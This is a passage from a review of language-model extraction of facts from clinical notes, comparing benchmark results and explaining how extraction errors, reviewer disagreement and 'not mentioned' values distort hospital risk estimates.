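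6. **Resolve conflicts.** Notes from different years may call a patient a smoker, an ex-smoker and a non-smoker. The pipeline should keep each statement with its date and then apply a fixed rule, such as taking the latest statement but never letting "never" replace "former". Within a note, Chen and colleagues gave priority to the section with the doctor's assessment and plan.
7. **Check a sample by hand.** The check should come after the last change to the pipeline, as it did for *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a large set of values extracted from MIMIC discharge summaries.

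The hand check needs to include notes where the model answered "not stated" as well as notes where it gave a value. Reviewers who read only the positive answers can estimate the PPV but cannot find missed cases. Rare conditions also need larger samples. If 2% of patients have a condition, a random sample of 200 notes contains about four cases, and missing one lowers the measured sensitivity by 25 percentage points.

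### Lung disease notes at Stanford

Chen and colleagues asked 12 models the same 10 yes-or-no questions about diagnosis, treatment and progression for each of the 100 test patients, and ran every question 10 times. The notes had a median length of 1,788 words. Three lung specialists answered the questions independently and then met to agree on the reference answers.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
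|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| o1 | 97.3% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0% | 79.6% | 95.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.2% | 93.8% | 53.5% |
| Specialists, individual answers | 96.2% | – | – |

Seven of the 12 models did not differ significantly from the specialists in accuracy. A hospital can run the top model, gpt-oss-120b, on its own computers, so patient data need not leave the hospital.

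The ranking of the other models is less informative because the team refined its prompts with GPT-4o, which may have favored models from the same company, and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched off. The comparison with humans is also unusual because the specialists helped set the answers used to score them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the human score.

Accuracy depended heavily on the question. Every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost always right about sarcoidosis, a diagnosis that usually rests on a biopsy and appears plainly in the note. Accuracy was generally between 80% and 90% on whether a patient's breathing symptoms had progressed. Some notes reported more coughing in the history but "clinically stable" in the assessment, partly because doctors had carried text forward from earlier visits. The specialists also disagreed more on this question.

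The team also asked two models to choose among seven disease categories in one step. Accuracy was 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The yes-or-no results were higher, but their average includes some easy questions, and the team had not refined the seven-way prompt.

### What a high sensitivity can hide

The largest human reference standard among the 2026 studies comes from Calgary. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used chart reviews of 10,659 adults admitted to hospital between 2017 and 2022 to test how well several open models identified long-term illnesses from the notes. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a mean sensitivity of 0.97 across conditions but a mean PPV of 0.4.

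These averages can be illustrated with a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a condition on which each model performs at its average level.

| Model | Sensitivity | PPV | Cases found | Cases missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 97 | 3 | about 145 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 96 | 4 | about 41 |
| Phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 81 | 19 | about 24 |

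The smallest model finds nearly every case, but three in five of its flags are wrong. A hospital that copied the model's answers into its records would list about 145 patients as having a disease that the reviewers did not find, and these errors would carry over into any risk estimate that used the field. The model could still be useful for screening, since a nurse who checked its flags would read about 240 charts and find 97 of the 100 cases.

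A model can easily achieve high sensitivity by answering "yes" too often. Mukherjee and colleagues tested a very small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and found a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 15.1%. Of the reference labels, 15.1% were positive, so the model had in effect answered "yes" every time.

Martin and colleagues report that results varied considerably between conditions, so a hospital would need the figures for the condition it is interested in. Some of the apparent false positives may be real illnesses that the chart reviewers missed.

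### Forty-six models and 29 conditions

Models scored much lower on Mukherjee and colleagues' benchmark than in the Stanford study. The team used 180 admission notes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 200 MIMIC discharge notes, and asked 46 models whether each note showed each of 29 conditions. The conditions came from the Elixhauser list, a standard set of illnesses that patients may have alongside their main one. The benchmark appeared in November 2026, but the commercial models tested were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about two years old by then.

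Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had the highest F1 score at 72.5%, with a sensitivity of 75.6% and a PPV of 69.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close at 72.2%, with fewer false positives but more missed cases. Larger models had a much better PPV than smaller ones but only slightly better sensitivity. Newer open models tended to miss more cases than older ones but produce fewer false positives.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. Its sensitivity was 90% and its PPV 96% at Stanford, compared with 64% and 79% here. The model was nominally the same, so the difference must come mostly from the task and the reference standard.

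One likely cause is the prompt. Chen and colleagues wrote detailed rules for each question, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues used one general wording for all 29 conditions and did not tell the models whether a past illness counted. Many of the conditions must also be inferred from drugs or test results. For example, a note may list a low sodium level without using the words "electrolyte disorder".

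The reference standard is another possible cause. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the MIMIC notes, with a senior radiologist supervising both. No note had two independent sets of labels. The resident found peptic ulcer disease in 23.5% of the MIMIC notes, and the student in 4.4% of the NIH notes. The patients differed, but the gap is large enough that the two readers may have used different definitions. If they did, some of the model outputs counted as errors may be correct.

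How a study handles unanswered questions can also affect the scores. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded missing and unreadable responses, which made up under 3% of the total for 42 of the models. But Qwen 1 14B gave no usable answer 65% of the time. Its F1 score was 58.7% with those cases excluded and 5.4% with them counted as mistakes.

### Models trained for Dutch notes

Many hospitals cannot send notes to an outside company, and many do not write in English. Spiero and colleagues addressed both problems with two Dutch models, MedRoBERTa.nl and RobBERT, that run on modest local hardware. They trained each model to label nine signs and symptoms of a chest infection as "present", "absent" or "not reported" in each note. The notes were short, averaging 63 tokens.

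Trained on 1,600 labelled notes, MedRoBERTa.nl had an average F1 score of 0.74 across the three answers and nine symptoms, and RobBERT had 0.69. Performance mostly levelled off after about 800 notes. F1 scores were highest, up to 0.87, for fever, an ill appearance and crackling sounds in the lungs, which doctors recorded often and with a reasonable mix of yes and no. Confusion appeared in only 3% of the notes and remained hard to detect no matter how many training notes the team added.

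When the team prompted the same two models with written instructions and up to three examples, the F1 score fell to 0.08 because the models gave nearly every patient the same answer. This is weak evidence about prompting in general, since neither model was built to follow instructions. The team had to attach a text generator and train it on machine-translated conversations between patients and doctors. The Stanford results show that prompting works much better with models designed for it.

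### Notes from Pakistan

A model can also fail because local doctors write differently from the doctors whose notes it was trained on. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested this with 200 notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. Six clinicians labelled phrases in the notes, and a majority vote decided the reference answer. The team then compared training four medical language models on public US notes with training them on the local notes.

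| Trained on | Tested on | F1, problems, tests and treatments | F1, drug details |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notes | US notes | 0.84–0.87 | 0.94–0.96 |
| US notes | Pakistani notes | 0.58–0.71 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes | 0.78–0.83 | 0.86–0.91 |

A hospital in Lahore that relied on the published US scores would therefore have expected far better results than it got. Training on just 120 local notes recovered much of the loss. The models trained in Pakistan also did badly on US notes, so the problem is a mismatch between places rather than something peculiar to Pakistani records. Differences in how the labelling teams marked phrases could explain part of the mismatch.

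GPT-3.5 was an exception. Despite having no local training, it achieved F1 scores for problems, tests and treatments of 0.91 on the Pakistani notes and 0.77 on the US notes. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broader training made it more robust, but its scores may also have been calculated differently. Its accuracy equals its sensitivity in all four concept-extraction tests, which happens when software averages sensitivity across all labels, weighting each by its frequency. The other models' figures do not show this pattern, so it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 really beat the locally trained models.

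### BRIDGE and the models tested since

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest benchmark of clinical text, tested 95 models on 87 tasks from 59 sets of clinical text in nine languages. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of each task's main measure. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best zero-shot score, 44.8. The best score rose to 55.5, from Gemini-1.5-Pro, when the prompt included five worked examples. Instructions to reason step by step lowered most models' scores.

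| Type of task | Best zero-shot score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting a text into categories | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical phrases | 49.4 |
| Finding phrases together with details such as timing or severity | 31.8 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

An overall score of 44.8 averages accuracy with measures of how closely a generated text overlaps a reference text, so it is not the percentage of answers the model got right. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation. BRIDGE also covers summaries, advice to patients and predictions such as death in hospital, so the overall score is a poor guide to extraction. The scores for finding phrases are more relevant, although a model can lose points for marking "severe chest pain" where the reference has "chest pain". The five examples helped a great deal on these tasks, probably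 because they showed the models what the labelling teams wanted.

Wu and colleagues contrast BRIDGE, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2, with medical licensing questions, on which it scored 92. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, the announcement from the team's institution, Mass General Brigham, pairs the 92 with 44.8 as if both scores came from the same model. The gap is real, but the tests differ in scoring as well as difficulty, so it does not measure how much worse models are at real notes than at exams.

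*BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), a public leaderboard from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, had grown to 107 models by 8 April 2026. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model, now has the highest zero-shot score, at 46.7. Biomni-R0, a biomedical model, was also added in November 2025, according to the *BRIDGE Leaderboard* (2025) log. The most recent commercial models the leaderboard names are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so BRIDGE does not show what the leading systems of 2026 can do.

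Two other benchmarks cover newer models. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) measures the share of facts in a reference answer that a model retrieves from a patient's record. Claude Opus 4.7 retrieved 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT 5.4 72%.

Questions in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) have four possible answers: "yes", "no", the record lacks the information, or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 0.70 out of 1. All 16 models scored lower on the missing and ambiguous cases than on the "yes" cases. Claude Opus 5's score dropped modestly, from 0.76 to 0.67, but Kimi K2.7 Code's dropped from 0.74 to 0.35 when the information was missing. Models therefore need the option to answer "not stated", but some do not use it well.

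### Kinds of error

Extraction errors fall into five groups, and each needs its own check.

| Error | Example from Mrs. Marsh's note | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | "Smoked 20 a day" (the note gives no amount) | Search the note for the quoted passage |
| Missed mention | "Smoking: not stated" | Have a person read notes where the model found nothing |
| Wrong date | "Stopped furosemide on 3 March" (she ran out two weeks earlier) | Extract the date and its wording as a separate field |
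| Wrong person | "Died in January" (her husband did) | Ask whom the statement describes |
| Inference presented as fact | "Depression: yes" (from the bereavement and "not coping") | Require a passage that names the condition |

Missed mentions seem to be far more common than invented values, though invented values get most of the public attention. In the retrieval benchmark, even the best model left out more than a fifth of the reference facts. The answers also contained many facts that the reference answers did not, so the team checked a sample of 50 queries for invented facts. The patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts, and most of the extra material was true but unnecessary.

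A missed mention can also lead a model to make a false statement. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on physicians' tasks in a working record system, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 made fewer such errors and searched the records more often, so the cause may have been too little searching rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

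*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models used as checkers are better at verifying what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it leaves out. The researchers planted most of the errors and did not test human judges for comparison. The result is still plausible, because a checker can compare a stated fact with one passage but must read everything to find a missing one.

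Models can misdate results when a note repeats old ones. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a project on predicting the course of dementia, a clinician checked scores from three standard dementia scales that a model had extracted from 600 notes. The model was right in 589 notes, or 98%. The 11 errors included scores with the wrong date. Even with accuracy this high, such errors matter for trends because one misdated score can make a patient seem to decline suddenly or recover.

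Errors about whose condition a note describes are harder to quantify. In one BRIDGE task, from a 2010 research challenge, models classify a medical problem as present, absent, possible or somebody else's. Gemma 4 31B scores 41 on this task and 50 on the companion task of finding the phrases. The classification score combines all the categories, so it does not show how often a model attributes a relative's disease to the patient.

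Whether an inference counts as an error depends on how the field is defined. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to check whether the note "explicitly" states that the patient has interstitial lung disease, but also to accept a prescription for nintedanib, a drug against lung scarring, as a yes. That is sensible for building a disease registry, but someone could later mistake the "yes" for a doctor's diagnosis. A separate field recording whether the answer was stated or inferred would prevent this.

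### Which fields are reliable

No study compares all kinds of field under the same conditions, so the grades below are rough.

| Kind of field | Reliability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis that doctors name plainly | High | Nearly 100% accuracy for sarcoidosis in Chen and colleagues; F1 of 93% for hypertension with GPT and Claude models in Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Labelled score or measurement | High | 98% correct in *Dementia-R1* |
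| Drug name, dose and frequency | High with local training | F1 of 0.86 to 0.91 for drug details in Hasheminasab and colleagues |
| Common sign or symptom | Moderate | F1 up to 0.87 in Spiero and colleagues |
| One of several related diagnoses | Moderate | 88% to 91% accuracy in Chen and colleagues |
| Change in symptoms over time | Low | Generally 80% to 90% accuracy in Chen and colleagues, with more disagreement among specialists |
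| Rare or loosely worded symptom | Low | Confusion and chills in Spiero and colleagues |
| Missing or ambiguous information | Low | Lower scores for all 16 models in *CliniCARE-Bench* |
| Standard medical code | Low | Best zero-shot score of 9.9 in BRIDGE |

An accuracy of 80% to 90% is low here because yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by chance. If 80% of patients were stable, a model that always answered "no progression" would be right 80% of the time.

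Scores for rare conditions can be misleading, either too high or too low. In Mukherjee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT and Claude models reached an F1 of 100% for HIV, but only 12 notes had that label. The open models averaged below 20% on drug abuse, which had nine positive notes. The commercial models averaged about 77% on it, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more.

A model's mistakes in assigning diagnosis codes are easier to work around than its mistakes in reading notes. A hospital can have the model copy the doctor's words ("type 2 diabetes") and use an ordinary lookup program to find the code, E11.9. Symptom progression has no such workaround, because the notes themselves are hard to interpret.

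### When reviewers disagree

A model cannot be more accurate than its reference standard allows anyone to measure. Researchers estimate the quality of that standard by having several people label the same notes. Simple percentages of agreement are too generous, since two people who guessed would sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

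Kappa for the three Stanford specialists was 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to read this as disagreement on 10% to 12% of cases. The models' error rates imply that about a third of the reference answers were "yes". Two people answering at random at that rate would agree 56% of the time, so a kappa of 0.88 means that two specialists agreed on about 95% of answers. All three must have failed to agree on about 8% of questions. Given that disagreement, the difference between the best model's 97.5% and the specialists' 96.2% is too small to mean much.

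The three reviewers resolved their disagreements in a meeting, where a senior or more confident colleague can sway the others. Chen and colleagues mention this risk and recommend an independent judge.

Agreement is harder to interpret when nearly everything is correct. In the check of *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, three doctors compared extracted values with the source text, with two of them reviewing each of 50 cases. The team reported the statistic Gwet's AC1 because the high share of correct extractions inflates raw agreement. The choice of statistic can change the result greatly. In an invented example, two doctors each approve 95% of extractions and agree on 94%. Chance agreement under kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, which gives 0.93. Yet both doctors rejected only a quarter of the extractions that either rejected, and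 readers need that figure to judge whether reviewers can spot errors.

Reviewers may also have used information that the model never received. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, trained registry staff had produced the reference labels from both written reports and structured tables. A model that read only the reports would be marked wrong for missing a fact that was only in a table. The researchers therefore used a model to judge whether the text held enough evidence for each label. This method is fairer, but if the judging model overlooks the same sentence as the model being tested, a real omission can be mistaken for missing evidence.

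Comparing notes with tables takes judgement. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), pairs of trained annotators checked whether 105 clinical notes were consistent with the patients' tables. Their agreement score was 0.888 before they resolved their disagreements, and they consulted medical professionals on difficult cases.

### A correct extraction from a wrong chart

Reviewers can agree completely on what a chart contains even when the chart is wrong. Suppose a patient still smokes but told her doctor that she stopped in 2010. The model extracts "former", two nurses who read the chart also choose "former", and the extraction is scored as correct. Copied text makes this worse, because one wrong statement can appear in twenty later notes and look like independent confirmation.

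Diagnoses have the same problem. In the German sepsis study, clinicians had named sepsis in only half of the severe cases, so a model asked whether a note contains the word "sepsis" could agree with human readers on every note and still miss the other half.

Checking whether the chart itself is accurate requires evidence from outside it. A blood or urine test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, could check Mrs. Marsh's answer about smoking, and a pharmacy's dispensing record could confirm that she had not collected her furosemide.

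## How extraction errors change a risk estimate

When an extractor misreads a note, the prediction model receives an incorrect value that looks just like a correct one. A model trained on such data learns the risk of patients flagged as having a condition, who are not quite the same group as the patients who have it. For a yes/no field, a short calculation gives the effect on the risk estimate.

### The formula for a yes/no field

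Suppose an extractor flags patients who have stopped taking a prescribed drug, as Mrs. Marsh had. Patients who have stopped return to hospital within 30 days with probability p₁, and everyone else returns with probability p₀. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the counterpart of PPV, the share of "no" results that are right. The flagged and unflagged groups each mix patients who have stopped with patients who have not, so:

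risk if flagged = PPV × p₁ + (1 − PPV) × p₀

risk if not flagged = (1 − NPV) × p₁ + NPV × p₀

difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

The formula holds only if errors are unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same true status. This means patients whose lapse the extractor missed must return as often as patients whose lapse it found, and wrongly flagged patients must return as often as other patients who kept taking the drug.

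In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the 100 who have stopped taking a drug have a risk of 30%, and the other 900 have a risk of 10%. An extractor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900. Half of the 180 flags are correct, so the PPV is 0.50, and the flagged patients have a risk of 20%. Of the 820 unflagged patients, 810 are still taking the drug, so the NPV is 0.988, and the unflagged patients have a risk of 10.2%. The extraction errors reduce the estimated risk difference from 20 percentage points to 9.8.

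That is a large loss for an extractor that is right 90% of the time. *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) gives a loss of only 20% for the same sensitivity and specificity, but says the loss can be greater when one answer is much more common than the other. The formula also gives 20% when half of the patients have the condition, because PPV and NPV are then both 0.90.

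The two kinds of error also do unequal damage. The table shows the same 1,000 patients with three different extractors.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 20.0% | 10.2% | 9.8 points |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 20.5% | 10.0% | 10.5 points |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 28.2% | 10.2% | 18.0 points |

Removing nine-tenths of the missed cases adds less than one point to the difference, while removing nine-tenths of the false flags adds about eight. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* derives the same pattern for vaccine studies, where specificity matters most when few people are vaccinated and sensitivity when many are.

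Results from a simulation in *Linking Potentially Misclassified Healthy Food Access to Diabetes Prevalence* (2025) were close to the formula's predictions. With a PPV of 0.5 and an NPV of 0.75, the formula predicts that an association will shrink by 75%, and in the simulation it shrank by 74.6%. With a PPV of 0.6 and the same NPV, the predicted reduction is 65% and the simulated reduction was 64.8%.

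The forecasts are still right on average when the difference is smaller. The model gives flagged patients a risk of 20%, and 20% of them return, so it is well calibrated. But it can no longer tell these patients apart, since 90 people with a true risk of 30% and 90 people with a true risk of 10% all receive 20%.

### Replacing the extractor

Now suppose the hospital installs a better extractor, with a specificity of 0.99, and leaves the risk model unchanged. The new extractor flags 99 patients, 90 of them correctly, and about 28% of the flagged patients return. The risk model still predicts a 20% chance of return for them, because it was trained on the old extractor's flags. It predicts 112 returns among all 1,000 patients, but 120 occur.

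The AUROC of this single field rises from 0.568 to 0.576, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would record an improvement even though the probabilities for its highest-risk patients had become too low.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated moving models with continuous inputs to settings where measurements were more or less precise. When a one-input model moved to a setting with more precise measurements, its AUROC rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, but its calibration slope, which should be 1, was between 2.2 and 3.2. A slope of 2 means that patients' real risks are twice as spread out as the predicted ones on the log-odds scale. Less precise measurements lowered the AUROC and gave slopes well below 1, which means the predictions were too extreme. The damage was smaller in models with another input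 that stayed the same. This suggests that a new extractor would do less harm to a model with many structured inputs than to one that depends on a single extracted field.

Replacing the model can also make flags less reliable. In the Calgary comparison by Martin and colleagues, mean PPV was 0.70 for Llama-3-70B and 0.40 for Llama 3.2 3B. With the true risks used here, patients flagged by the larger model would have an average risk of 24%, and those flagged by the smaller model 18%.

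A revised prompt or a different choice of notes can change the meaning of a flag as much as a new language model can, so the extractor's version is part of the prediction model. Before switching extractors, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past notes and refit the risk model to the new values. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) describes a way to estimate the effect of an expected change in measurement when the new values do not exist yet. Its example is body mass index as a predictor of diabetes.

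### Wrong diagnosis codes

The formula doesn't depend on where a flag comes from, so it applies equally to diagnosis codes. Daskivich and colleagues found that problem lists contained 23% of the heart failure cases in the notes. If the specificity is 0.98 (an assumed figure) and 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, the list names 41 patients, 23 of them correctly. If the true risk is 30% for patients with heart failure and 10% for those without, the average risk is 21.2% for listed patients and 11.6% for unlisted patients.

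The list's difference of 9.6 points is almost the same as the 9.8 points from the extractor with 90% sensitivity and specificity, although the list misses 77 cases and the extractor misses 10. But the extractor ranks patients better, with an AUROC of 0.568 against 0.518, because the list gives a higher risk to so few people. A comparison of notes and codes therefore needs to report how many patients each source identifies, as well as how strongly each is associated with the outcome.

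Real codes can also violate the formula's assumption that coding errors are unrelated to death. In the German sepsis study by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, coded patients died more often than patients with severe sepsis as a whole, because coders had recorded the deadlier cases more often. If the errors had been unrelated to death, the coded group would have died at the same rate or a lower one, since wrongly coded patients would presumably have lowered the average death rate.

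### Errors that depend on the outcome

Notes have the same problem. Clinicians write more about sicker patients, so those patients' notes are more likely to mention any given fact, including an irrelevant one.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, with a 30% risk of death, and the other 800 have a 10% risk. One in five patients in each group had an appendectomy as a child, which does not affect their risk. Doctors mention the operation for 90% of the severely ill patients who had it and for 50% of the others who had it. A program that reads every note perfectly identifies 116 patients as having had the operation. Of these, 16.2% die, compared with 13.7% of the remaining patients. The true risk is 14% with or without the operation. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* gives a similar example in which a database captures 90% of drug use in patients with a risk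 factor and 50% in patients without it. If the risk factor doubles the risk of the outcome, a harmless drug appears to raise that risk by 10%.

This result is wrong for a researcher studying the effects of appendectomy, but it is slightly useful for a prediction model because the flag partly indicates severe illness. The benefit disappears if doctors change how they write, and it would be small for a model that already has good measures of severity from the structured record.

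Researchers can test whether extraction errors depend on the outcome by calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with and without it, using the formulas in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*. If the rates match, the errors are unrelated to the outcome. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate cancer scans, has a suitable design, in which two annotators will check the charts of at least 200 patients, sampled according to whether they have clinically significant cancer.

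For uncommon facts, though, 200 charts are too few, because splitting the sample by outcome leaves even fewer true cases in each group.

### "Not mentioned" and "absent"

In the appendectomy example, the program correctly reports what each note contains. The error arises when someone stores "not mentioned" as "no".

If doctors mention a lapse in treatment in the charts of only 60 of the 100 patients who had one, extraction that captures every mention has a sensitivity of 100% against the chart but 60% against the truth. The estimated difference in risk between flagged and unflagged patients barely changes, at 19.1 points, because every flagged patient did have a lapse. But the 40 patients whose lapses went unmentioned receive a risk estimate of 11% when their true risk is 30%, and checking the extraction against the chart would find no errors.

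Fixed clinical scores are especially vulnerable because a rule sets their points, with no training step that could reveal the risk of patients with missing information. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six standard calculations, including the HEART score for chest pain. A language model labelled each input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated which scores were still possible and queried a simulated doctor only for facts that could change the risk category.

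A HEART score of 0 to 3 is low risk and a score of 4 to 6 is moderate. If the note supports 2 points and the troponin result, worth 0 to 2 points, is missing, the total could be from 2 to 4, so the code prompts for the troponin result. If the note supports 0 points, the total is low risk whatever the result, so the code does not prompt for it.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor, this method chose the right category in 99.4% of cases. When the code treated missing inputs as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the code put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. That share would probably be smaller in an ordinary mix of patients, because the study deliberately included many incomplete notes (half of them left the category undetermined).

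Overall accuracy can hide underestimates of risk. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, treating missing inputs as normal was right in 88.0% of cases. The more careful method was right in 87.0%, scoring lower because unresolved cases counted as wrong. But treating missing inputs as normal put 8.4% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.3% for the careful method.

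Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Authors write case reports to describe one patient thoroughly, so everyday hospital notes may well leave out more.

A trained prediction model can keep "not mentioned" as a third value, alongside "present" and "absent", and learn the average risk for patients in that group. This is better than merging it with "absent", especially for a field that many notes leave out, such as fever in the Dutch chest infection notes. The learned average depends on when local doctors choose to mention fever, so it may not hold at another hospital.

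### Tests on extracted data

The most direct way to measure how extraction errors change a risk estimate is to build the same prediction model twice for the same patients, once from extracted values and once from values entered by hand. In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) studied 1,166 patients with suspected stroke at a hospital in Seoul, using a small local model, Llama 3 8B, to extract values from neurologists' notes. They had the data to compare the two versions of the prediction model but did not report that comparison.

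| Stage | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.9% |
| After rules that catch impossible values | 74.8% |
| After the model rechecks its answers against passages from the note | 86.0% |
| After clinicians review 24.8% of the records | 97.0% |

Kim and colleagues used the final values to predict which patients would be disabled or dead three months after discharge. The best of their three prediction models had an AUROC of 0.816. Two clinicians had annotated all 1,166 records by hand, but the team used those annotations only to score the extraction. For comparison with their predictions, they cite AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89 from earlier work with manually curated data and a pooled AUROC of 0.79 from a meta-analysis. They conclude that automation need not make the data less useful.

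This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the other studies had different patients and different models. The test set also contained only about 43 patients with a poor outcome. With so few, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.90, which is much wider than the published 0.784 to 0.847 and contains all the comparison figures. Clinicians had also corrected some of the values, so the result does not show how well fully automatic extraction would do. Uncorrected errors could have a considerable effect, because the initial stroke severity score was among the strongest predictors and the language model alone misread it by an average of 2.0 points in a group whose median score was 3.

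Other studies ran the same analysis on extracted and reference data, but none tested predictions for individual patients. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* repeated common lung cancer research analyses with expert-abstracted and machine-extracted data and reached similar conclusions from both. Its extraction models were trained on expert-abstracted records, which is a favorable setting. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, survival curves from extracted data were nearly identical to the true ones for 80 synthetic leukemia patients. Adding typing errors to a set of 40 letters did not reduce extraction accuracy, but contradictions and missing facts reduced it substantially.

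Errors in preparing data can reverse the sign of an estimated effect, as a non-medical example shows. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had language models write code to prepare survey data, then compared regressions on the results with regressions on the correct data. The best model's data gave identical coefficients. The worst model's code ran without warnings but changed the estimated effect of economic activity on income from −£38.64 to +£10.60.

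Overlap between inputs offers some protection against extraction errors. In *Dementia-R1*, removing any one clinical score from the input left the AUROC for predicting dementia between 0.83 and 0.85, because the remaining scores carried much of the same information. An extraction error in one such score should therefore do little harm. This reasoning does not apply to a fact that appears only once in the record, such as Mrs. Marsh's uncollected tablets.

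### Corrections from a hand-checked sample

If people check a sample of extracted values, researchers can use the results to estimate the true association. The simplest correction divides the observed difference by PPV + NPV − 1. In the worked example, dividing 9.8 by 0.488 recovers the true difference of 20 points. The estimate is less precise when fewer values are checked. If reviewers examine 100 flags and find 50 correct, the PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, and the corrected difference from 17 to 25 points.

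*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) extends this approach to several fields at once and to Cox models, which estimate how much each factor multiplies the rate of an event. Companies that sell extracted data often supply accuracy figures but not the hand-checked records. Sondhi proposes that they also publish a matrix showing how the true value of each field depends on all the extracted values. A researcher using the data then fits an ordinary Cox model and multiplies its coefficients by the inverse of the transposed matrix. For a single yes/no field, the matrix is the number PPV + NPV − 1.

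Accuracy figures for each field are not enough to predict the bias in a risk estimate, because errors in one field can depend on the value of another. If an extractor misses diabetes mainly in older patients, some of the effect of diabetes will look like an effect of age. An extractor with the same sensitivity and PPV that misses cases at random could produce a different bias.

In one of Sondhi's simulations, with 1,500 patients and 300 more for checking, the coefficient of a yes/no field with 76% accuracy shrank by half. The correction removed nearly all of this bias. It assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same true values, that true values depend roughly linearly on extracted ones, and that the outcomes are correct. Yes/no fields fit the linear assumption poorly. In a second simulation that departed only mildly from that assumption, the 95% intervals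 for those fields' coefficients contained the true value in about 88% of runs.

Prediction-powered inference, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarizes, measures the extractor's error directly. In the worked example, the extractor flags 18% of patients. If reviewers check a random 200 patients and find that the extractor flagged 36 but only 20 of the 200 had stopped their drug, it overcounts by 8 percentage points, and the corrected share is 10%. The same adjustment works for regression estimates. The method works even when errors depend on the outcome, which is a major advantage with clinical notes, but it needs a random sample and correct human labels. A related method, design-based supervised learning, lets researchers give some records a higher chance of selection, as long as they know each record's chance. *Beyond Hard Labels* adds that keeping the language model's probability for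 each answer, rather than only its top choice, can make the corrected estimates more precise.

Validation records need to be sampled at random, which rules out some convenient validation sets. The stroke study *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* compared models only on items that had a reference label and a valid answer from one particular model. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but it leaves out records with missing information, where errors may be most common.

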